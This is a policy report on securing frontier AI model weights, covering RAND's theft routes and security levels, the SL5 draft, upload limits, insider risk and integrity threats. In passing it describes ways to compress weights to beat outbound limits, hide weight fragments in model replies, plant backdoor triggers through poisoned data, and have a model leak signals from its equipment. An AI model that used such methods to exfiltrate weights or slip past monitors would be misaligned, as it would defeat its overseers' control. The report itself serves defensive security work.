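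The best-known test of whether a seal identifies trustworthy companies looked at privacy seals on websites. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that held a seal with independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the leading issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites with a seal from a rival scheme, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy. Edelman's explanation was that a lax seal appeals most to companies that need it to look trustworthy. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit demands far more work than those seals did, so his figures do not apply to it, but the difference between the two schemes suggests that the certifier's rigour matters.

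TRUSTe told the public that every year it rechecked all the companies it had certified. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

Outside auditors had certified the Dutch company DigiNotar under a European standard for companies that issue digital credentials, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real website. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false credentials, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Investigators found that a single login with a weak password gave access to all the servers that issued credentials, and that the servers they examined had no antivirus software. One case doesn't show how often certified companies fail, but an audit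 is supposed to catch basic faults like these.

There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, too few for a statistical study of whether certification reduces breaches among them. Suppose that 4% of uncertified companies and 3% of certified ones suffer a serious breach each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 5,300 companies in each group, even if the groups were otherwise alike. Evidence about frontier developers' security therefore has to come from examining and attacking their particular defences.

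## Model-weight theft and what general security standards miss

Model weights hold most of the value of an expensive training run, but a developer has to decrypt them and load them onto many machines to serve its customers. A thief needs only one complete copy and can use it immediately, and the developer cannot take it back. RAND (2024) notes that a model's architecture is easier to steal because an engineer can memorize it, but a thief with only the architecture still needs the data and computing power to train a model.

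### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's catalogue lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. RAND's researchers drew on published cases and interviews with just over 30 specialists. They included a method if they found evidence that attackers had used it against a real system, if most of the specialists who commented thought it new but likely, or if several specialists vouched for cases that remain secret.

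| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the laboratory has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving away a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Stealing a secret that lets the attacker forge credentials |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights |
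| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Inferring an encryption key from a machine's electricity use |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device inside the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier that holds the laboratory's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

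Most of these routes would work against a bank as well as an AI laboratory, so general security standards cover most of them. SP 800-53, for example, has controls for staff, suppliers and buildings as well as computers. However, RAND judged eight of the routes feasible for leading state attackers but probably not for criminals or other less capable groups. A company that plans its security around criminals has little reason to defend against those eight.

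RAND warns that strong defences in one category do not make up for weak ones in another. Suppose a laboratory's defences have a 95% chance of holding in each of the nine categories, and an attacker tries all nine. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all nine hold is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Perfecting one category raises this only to 66%, whereas letting one slip to 50% lowers it to 33%. The example overstates the risk in one respect, because a real attacker often has to combine several routes to reach the weights and get them out.

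### Why a baseline does not rule out a state attack

Organisations choose a NIST baseline according to the harm a loss would cause, but two systems with the same rating can attract very different attackers. A hospital's patient system and a laboratory's weight store might both need the high baseline, and so start from the same list of controls. The hospital mainly faces criminals who want a ransom, while a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get into the laboratory. Confirming that the laboratory has applied the listed controls therefore does not establish that they would stop the intelligence service.

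Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary security requirements do not stop state attackers. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign governments could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. Infrastructure sectors have security requirements and the money to meet them, though many of their systems differ greatly from those that store model weights.

A laboratory that meets the high baseline may also have added enough controls to keep a state out, and NIST encourages organisations to tailor their controls to the threats they face. But an outsider cannot tell from compliance with the baseline alone whether the laboratory has done so. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers protect unreleased weights with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or an approximate equivalent such as SP 800-172 or the high baseline. Of these, only SP 800-172 was written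 specifically to defend against advanced attackers, so two laboratories could both follow the recommendation and have very different protection.

Developers have themselves claimed only partial protection against states. The stricter security tier that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover a state that develops a new chain of attacks to steal the weights. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some other developers have made no public commitments on security.

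### Standards for classified systems

A sceptic could say that the gap comes from looking at the wrong standards, since governments have long had standards for protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services. RAND's highest security level requires protection equivalent to that of Top Secret information. Thiergart and colleagues take their building requirements from US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, including shielding to stop equipment from leaking readable signals.

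Their draft also shows why a laboratory cannot simply adopt the government's rules. One difficulty is that a frontier model runs on large numbers of accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI, and the weights are unencrypted inside them. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to prevent its host computer from reading the weights, even if an attacker controls that computer. But Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators partly depend on the host's main processor for this protection, and manufacturers do not claim that commercial accelerators resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to ask for them long before it needs them.

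Research would also slow down. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves that hold weights, and staff there have to test and sign all code before running it, so an engineer could not change a line and rerun an experiment within a minute. The draft allows faster work elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the weights. It may also prevent training one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks.

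Staff vetting is harder for a private company, which cannot grant security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting as the closest feasible substitute, but leave open whether this would be enough without government help. The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also gave priority to vetting adapted for AI work and to government sharing of classified threat intelligence. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. They disclose that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations, but do not list vetting or intelligence sharing among them.

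Thiergart and colleagues wrote most of their requirements as additions to existing SP 800-53 controls, and the construction of facilities was the only area where they found no direct equivalent. Much of the knowledge needed to resist attacks by a state is therefore already available. A private laboratory mainly lacks suitable accelerators, the government's powers to investigate staff, and some equipment that only governments and their contractors can buy. Even with all of these, it could not be sure of preventing a breach, since US intelligence agencies are among the well-defended organisations that RAND says have suffered severe ones.

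### Two analyses of the gap

Two think tanks have examined how well existing standards suit AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys several widely used documents, including the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It looks for assumptions in them that do not hold for a data centre that has a single owner and user and trains frontier models.

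The largest difference is in the network. Conventional defences mainly inspect traffic entering and leaving a data centre, at points such as firewalls. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators at very high volume, over connections that have no comparable inspection points. Monitoring tools that work in an office may be unable to keep up. If the operator suspects an intrusion, stopping the cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

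The Foundation also found that the standards give too little attention to checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model, and have no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or the sabotage of a training run. Cluster management systems are another concern, because an attacker who takes them over can reach many machines at once. The remaining gaps concern the firmware (built-in software) of specialised hardware, which comes from few suppliers, and signals that leak from equipment. NIST's draft on data centres, published five months later, raises several of the same problems.

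The Foundation recommends starting from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, which is also NIST's approach. It does not call the existing standards wrong or insufficient for the environments they were designed for. It compared documents with a type of data centre, so its analysis can show where guidance is missing but not how often attackers would succeed as a result.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives more attention to the attackers. It draws on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concludes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. The drafts from NIST and from Thiergart and colleagues have begun to fill that gap, but neither is a finished standard.

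IAPS identifies three neglected kinds of attack: reading secrets from a machine's power use or other emissions, tampering with hardware before installation, and moving weights out of the data centre. It says today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against the first kind, and that independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security, because a theft would harm national security and other firms as well as the company itself. It recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and adds protection against state attackers in later phases.

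### Limits on outbound traffic

The size of the weights helps the defender, because a limit on outbound traffic can make copying them very slow. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take 93 days.

The delay gives the developer time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this by giving the defender a fixed chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief who needs 93 days finishes undetected with a probability of 0.99⁹³, or 39%. The table also shows what happens if the thief first compresses the weights to an eighth of their size:

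| Outbound limit | Full file: time | Full file: chance of success | Compressed file: time | Compressed file: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Nearly 100% | Under 2 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 39% | 12 days | 89% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 0.01% | 116 days | 31% |

An upload limit built into the hardware still works after an attacker has taken over the machines behind it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes this case in detail. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it and says he is not a security expert, gives a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to remove the weights physically, and a 60% chance that restricting and compressing outbound traffic would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee. Some of RAND's specialists considered output limits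 extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Much of this disagreement may depend on how much data a laboratory has to send out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. Sending that much takes an average of 93 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the one-terabyte model in a day. Compressing the text sent to customers allows a tighter limit. In the paper's tests on real conversations, lossless compression reduced text to between a tenth and a fifth of its size. With the limit lowered to match, the theft would take five to ten days. A limit of 1 megabit per second would therefore be too low for a large commercial service, but it might suit a research cluster that sends out only short results. Thiergart and colleagues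 also assume that a laboratory's outputs are much smaller than its models, and say that it needs other controls if they are not.

The most direct threat to this defence is that a thief can compress the weights. A developer compresses a model only as far as it can while still running it efficiently, but a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with some additional training. Brown and colleagues report that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. They tested the lower figure on a small model, which lost little accuracy. The higher figures are less certain because they rest partly on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals. The table uses a factor of eight rather than 16 because its example starts from one byte per parameter, half the size at which developers usually publish such models.

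A thief may not need the whole file. The value of part of a model depends on the part, although Brown and colleagues assume it is far less than the value of the whole. Some companies adapt a public model by training a small add-on file. If the add-on is 100 megabytes, a thief can copy it out in about 13 minutes even at 1 megabit per second, then download the public model legally. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key, which is small enough to send almost instantly under any practical bandwidth limit.

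The limit doesn't prevent physical removal, since a one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers to travel on encrypted disks, which makes this risk more important because staff then have a regular reason to carry weights out of an enclave. The laboratory then depends on searches, escorts and careful control of the encryption keys.

An attacker inside the system might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that customers make so many requests that heavy traffic looks normal. But because a model's output is predictable, the developer can check whether the model would plausibly have produced a given reply.

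### Copying, imitation and alteration

A laboratory that defines weight theft as an outsider accessing and copying the weights covers break-ins but leaves out other ways of losing control of a model.

A researcher who is allowed to load a model's weights for her experiments could copy the file to a disk before leaving for a competitor. Access enforcement would work as designed and still not stop her, because she would be using her own login and has permission to read the file. The laboratory's mistake would be to let permission to read the weights include the ability to take them away. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" among its human intelligence routes, and its specialists generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. A restricted interface would let the researcher run her experiments without holding the file. The same precaution applies to an AI agent with permission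 to use the weights.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from a public interface, is harder to classify. The rival never touches the weights, and a customer may be entitled to make each request. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue, but Brown and colleagues treat it as a separate problem and note that imitations usually perform much worse than the original. The developer may still lose much of the commercial value it was trying to protect. A traffic limit designed to stop a terabyte file does little against distillation, because the rival only needs the answers. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts and limit how much each one can ask.

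A more ambitious attacker could try to work out the weights from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Secretly altering a model breaches its integrity rather than its confidentiality. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect because the model's test scores would fall. A subverted model could do well on every test and write insecure code only when it recognised a particular customer. The most worrying kind of subverted model would pursue the attacker's aims in any situation, without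 needing a trigger, though they think current models lack the abilities this requires.

An attacker can corrupt a model without touching its stored weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route, and cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. A digital signature on the weights would not reveal the attack, because the developer would have signed an already corrupted model. So the laboratory also has to check where its data came from, test the finished model for hidden behaviour and monitor it in use. Banerjee and Aarne say that no framework comparable to RAND's sets out the threats and levels of protection for integrity.

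### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But weights had already leaked. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND was referring to these cases when it counted one irreversible leak and arguably a second. Neither leak required a break-in, because the companies had already given the weights to outsiders.

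Other incidents came close to weight theft or involved different secrets. A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets about chips and data centres. The group that reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 used the model but is not known to have copied it. In 2023 an intruder breached OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no links to a foreign government.

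The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. IAPS noted that most AI companies were not required to report security incidents. Skilled intruders often remain undetected for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learns about most of the major state attacks they know of. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights as one way for a developer to recognise a stolen model, and found it reasonably hard to remove and inexpensive. The developer would still have to obtain the suspect copy to check it, and a government running a stolen model in secret is unlikely to provide one.

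## Security levels defined by the attacker

In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers who should be unable to steal a model's weights. Because there were few public cases of theft to learn from, RAND's researchers asked specialists which attackers could succeed by which routes, then worked out what a laboratory would need to stop them. AI companies, journalists and people drafting standards have since adopted the labels.

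### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the skill and resources behind them, and gives each category a matching level:

| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a modest effort | Weights kept off local devices, outside security reviews |
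| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, terrorists, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, decoy systems |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | State-sponsored groups and intelligence services | Output limits in hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same services, pursuing the few targets they want most | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

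The categories describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear at two levels. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A laboratory at SL4 might therefore be reasonably safe from a foreign service until the laboratory trained a model that the service wanted enough to justify one of those few operations.

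RAND also words the top level more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. This keeps the scale simple, but real attackers do not always fit it. A disgruntled engineer may have a login that a criminal syndicate lacks, but none of the syndicate's hacking skill. RAND puts both in the third category because defending against them costs about the same, and its list for SL3 combines the measures needed against each. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The scale also assumes that hostile states are foreign, and a laboratory whose own government spies on domestic companies would find it much harder to defend itself.

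### How the specialists scored each route

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, of whom 14 worked for frontier AI companies and six for government national security bodies. It asked them to score how feasible each route to the weights was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other routes to steal them. The specialists also had to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of trying.

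RAND then showed the specialists its provisional scores, revised the scores and held workshops where some specialists could argue in person. Most specialists commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where the specialists' opinions centred, and nobody could recalculate them from the answers. RAND overruled a specialist only when known attacks contradicted that specialist's claim.

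The scores helped to decide where each defence belongs. RAND starts from the weakest attackers who score above 1 on the route that the defence blocks. Suppose the specialists scored a route 1 for amateurs (less than a 20% chance of success), 1 for opportunistic professionals, 2 for criminal syndicates and 5 for leading states (more than 80%). The defence would enter the list at SL3, the level that corresponds to criminal syndicates, and a laboratory aiming for SL2 could leave the route open.

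Each score covers only one attempt, so a low score does not make a route safe to ignore. If ten groups acted independently and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The specialists largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, which deal with the weakest attackers, and differed over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 hardly overlapped. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how easily states could obtain large stocks of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The lists for SL4 and SL5 rely much more on informed guesses than the lists for lower levels. Further interviews may not resolve these disagreements, because the people with the best evidence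 on state attacks often cannot share it.

### A level compared with a baseline

A security level is a claim about which attackers would fail, whereas a baseline is a list of controls that an organisation selects according to the harm a loss would cause. For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark system with the measures its specialists considered the minimum. RAND says these benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

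An assessor can confirm that a laboratory has every measure on the SL3 list, but has to judge whether the laboratory would keep out a criminal syndicate. A flaw in how staff set up one measure could let the syndicate in. Another laboratory might achieve the same protection with different measures and fail the checklist. A company that says it "is at SL3" could therefore mean either that it has the listed measures or that it can keep the syndicate out.

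RAND chose fixed levels knowing that general frameworks had moved away from them. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, for example, lets each organisation set its own requirements, so two companies can reach very different ideas of adequate security. That works well enough when an organisation bears its own losses, but a stolen frontier model could harm people who had no say in the decision. RAND acknowledges that staff given a fixed list may attend to it and neglect the weaknesses of their own systems.

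The levels incorporate existing standards. SL3 includes SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 includes the High requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which build on the high baseline of SP 800-53. Compliance with FedRAMP High is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4 to those from the lower levels, so a laboratory that meets the high baseline still has to do most of the work to reach SL4.

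RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, 25% of attacks would get through two layers, 6% through four and 0.4% through eight. But these figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If there were a 5% chance that one flaw opened all eight, perhaps because they ran the same software, at least 5% of attacks would succeed.

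### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's 2024 study lists the measures for each level under its own headings and describes them in detail in an appendix. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, proposes a standard set of 262 controls for that one level, adapted from SP 800-53. The controls were chosen to address 31 attack routes that the report rates highly feasible. The 2024 study judged eight of its 38 routes to be beyond criminals and insiders, which leaves a similar number, 30.

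The SL3 list is easy to confuse with a NIST baseline because both draw their controls from the same catalogue. SL3 may look less demanding than the high baseline, which has about 370 controls and enhancements, but some of those protect against floods, power cuts and other losses that have nothing to do with theft. RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark required more than one person to authorise sensitive interactions with the weights, which no NIST baseline does. A laboratory that already meets the high baseline would still need to compare the two lists control by control.

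RAND designed the SL3 measures so that a laboratory could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. That makes SL3 a realistic target for a company that is about to release a more dangerous model. SL4 and SL5 may require the company to redesign its data centres.

A laboratory at SL3 remains exposed to the ordinary operations of a capable intelligence service. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or assurances about software at the most critical points. Its 2024 benchmarks therefore add confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running, and hardware enforcement of the limit on outbound data. Without these measures, an attacker exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the operating system might read the decrypted weights from a server's memory or, if software alone enforced the outbound limit, switch that limit off.

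State-backed insiders are another gap. SL3 covers disgruntled employees and corporate spies, but an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may have training, equipment and patience that they lack. At SL4, RAND adds a more advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. It also calls for a security team with experience of state attackers, which a company cannot gain by implementing a list of controls.

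### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. In a March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, Thiergart and colleagues began to work out what achieving it would take. The attacker they consider is an operation comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and spend years on the target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

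The task force wants laboratories to have the option of adopting SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore covers only what a laboratory has to start years in advance, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It contains 43 controls from 10 families of SP 800-53. A complete version would add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines, including those that the US Defense Department applies to cloud systems holding secret information. The draft was at version 0.1 after an update on June 4 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

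The design starts with an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and the machines that train, run and study them. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.

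Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Researchers outside still need results, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to make those results smaller. An enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer, or send a short plan for an experiment that less capable models outside would carry out. The draft does not specify a limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long stealing it should take.

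Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the weights from a compromised host computer. Data would reach each accelerator encrypted and stay encrypted until the accelerator had blocked the host from its memory. The accelerator would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access, and it would run only code that carries an approved digital signature.

Even with signatures, an attacker who controls the host might call approved operations in an order nobody intended and so copy out the weights piece by piece. The draft suggests two defences. The accelerator could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design does, or the laboratory could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second defence needs less help from chipmakers but more work from the laboratory's engineers.

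The draft's five levels of staff vetting run from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and candidates for the top two levels also go through interviews that check their character and reliability. Obligations increase with each level:

- The third level has to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
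- The fourth also has to give notice of travel.
- The fifth accepts restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company.

Only people at the fifth level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

For buildings, the draft adopts US intelligence rules, under which secure areas have interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Racks that hold protected models need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding partly because an advanced model might communicate with somebody outside by deliberately varying the signals that leak from its equipment.

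### How the draft fills in access controls

Four entries show how differently the SL5 draft treats the blanks in SP 800-53:

| Control | What SP 800-53 leaves open | Entry in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Which actions need two people | Left to the laboratory, with emphasis on the weights and their encryption keys |
| AC-4, information-flow enforcement | Which policies to enforce | Hold all outside data in a staging area, admit what passes screening and quarantine the rest |
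| AC-4(9), human reviews | What people review, and when | Quarantined data that automatic screening has flagged or could not process |
| AC-4(15), detection of unsanctioned information | What to look for | Content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model |

The draft gives more help with enforcing AC-3(2) than with listing the actions it should cover. It suggests splitting an encryption key so that neither of two custodians can use it alone. This is stronger than requiring two signatures on a form, because an intruder who takes over the approval software still has only part of the key.

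The AC-4 entries are more definite. Suppose a laboratory buys web pages for training. The pages arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal network, and software there scans them for poisoned text and other attacks. Pages that pass may enter the internal network. If the software flags a page or the result is inconclusive, the page stays in quarantine until a person reviews it, although a laboratory with too many flagged pages may review only a sample. Staff keep examples of the attacks they find and record which version of the software screened each item, so they can rescreen old data when the software improves.

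An assessor could check that the staging area exists and that nothing bypasses it. Checking that the screening works is much harder. The laboratory sets its own detection thresholds, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### What the draft leaves open

That weakness is one of three main questions on which Thiergart and colleagues ask for help. Their staging rule gives a laboratory a place to catch hostile data, but the laboratory will catch a skilled attacker's data there only if detection research advances, and Thiergart and colleagues are not certain it will. Until it does, a laboratory could have excellent defenses against intrusion and still train its model on text that a foreign intelligence service wrote for that purpose.

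Vetting is another open question. A company cannot search government intelligence files or compel a former employer to answer questions, so a well-prepared agent may pass its checks. Monitoring staff after hiring also raises legal problems, particularly under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new laws to vet staff well enough.

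The third question is whether any long-distance link between enclaves can be secured against a state attacker. If not, training one model at several sites becomes very difficult. A courier who delivers two terabytes on encrypted disks in 12 hours moves data at a respectable average of about 370 megabits per second. But the delay is a problem because machines training a model together normally exchange updates after every step, and a large run has many thousands of steps. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates by disk once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative. Without a secure link or a workable way to exchange updates by disk, a laboratory would have to fit its whole training run into one facility.

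A shorter item in the draft's appendix may matter just as much to outsiders. A government agency accredits the intelligence community's secure rooms, but under the draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager can approve the company's own rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. It gives outsiders little, because both officials work for the company that wants to use the building.

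### Could a private company reach SL5?

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He agrees with IAPS that companies will spend too little if left to themselves, and adds that a rival that spent less on security could pull ahead. He proposes that the US government own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first, and would run models but not train large ones from scratch.

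A company that waits for proof that it needs SL5 may act too late. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. He also describes the opposing case, that companies already have strong reasons to protect their work and that heavy regulation would slow American innovation. The task force tries to satisfy both sides by planning to prepare the parts that take longest now and decide later whether to adopt SL5. This compromise makes sense for staff training or chip design, but less for buildings, which cost nearly as much even if they never operate at SL5.

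The burden on researchers may be harder to accept than the financial cost. The specialists RAND interviewed argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. The SL5 draft relaxes its rules outside the enclaves, where AI models could run experiments in confined environments without a person first reviewing all the code. But the whole network is cut off from the internet, so a company could not use it to sell access to a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues expect the best models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. If they are wrong, a company would have to keep its best model off the market or hold another copy somewhere less secure, and spies would target that copy.

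Even a company that accepted all of this might not keep out a determined state. RAND warns against judging defences by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it against many targets at little extra expense. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states.

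The defences would also be hard to test. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot match. Without such tests, a company could install everything in the draft and still have little evidence that it had reached SL5. Companies might also refuse the most disruptive measures, adopt weaker substitutes and claim SL5 anyway.

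Working toward SL5 is still useful, because many of the measures would also hinder criminals, disloyal employees and less determined states. A company that falls short could be much harder to steal from, but it should describe the attackers it can stop rather than claim SL5.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

An attacker who can learn how a laboratory made its weights may not need to steal them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 routes by which such ideas can leak and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five categories of attacker. A few stolen ideas could save a rival a great deal of time and money, because better algorithms have been halving the computing power needed for a given performance about every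 eight months.

Limits on outbound data do almost nothing to protect ideas, because an engineer can give one away in a short conversation or a visitor can read it off a screen. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know a complete method. At ISL3 this means formal classification of information and separate parts of the network. At the top two levels it could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. These measures would probably disrupt research more than the equivalent rules for weights, since researchers use these ideas in nearly everything they do.

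A company can protect its weights and its ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 because it expects attackers to go after the weights. A company that claims "level 4" should therefore say which asset it means.

### What developers promise and what others have found

Developers set out their security commitments in their safety frameworks, which they rewrite often, so commitments from 2025 may no longer apply. The table shows three developers' published positions from that year and the most recent report on where two of them stood:

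| Developer | Published position in 2025 | Reported level, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A tier for Claude Opus 4 covering criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state attacks | At or just below SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties | None found |
| OpenAI | No concrete security measures for models that significantly raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism | At or just below SL3 |

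The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from Nevo, who criticised both. Google DeepMind named SL2, which does not cover organised criminals or insiders, a striking omission for a model that might help to kill large numbers of people. Because it named a level, readers could at least see which attackers it had left out. Nevo could not compare OpenAI's wording with the scale. The attackers in Anthropic's tier are largely those that SL3 should stop.

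The 2026 figures need more caution. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 4 that cited security assessments and two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. The article does not identify the assessors or specify whether they counted measures on RAND's list or tried to break in. If the report is right, both companies had roughly the protection that RAND thought a laboratory could put in place within a year, and neither could expect to stop a capable state.

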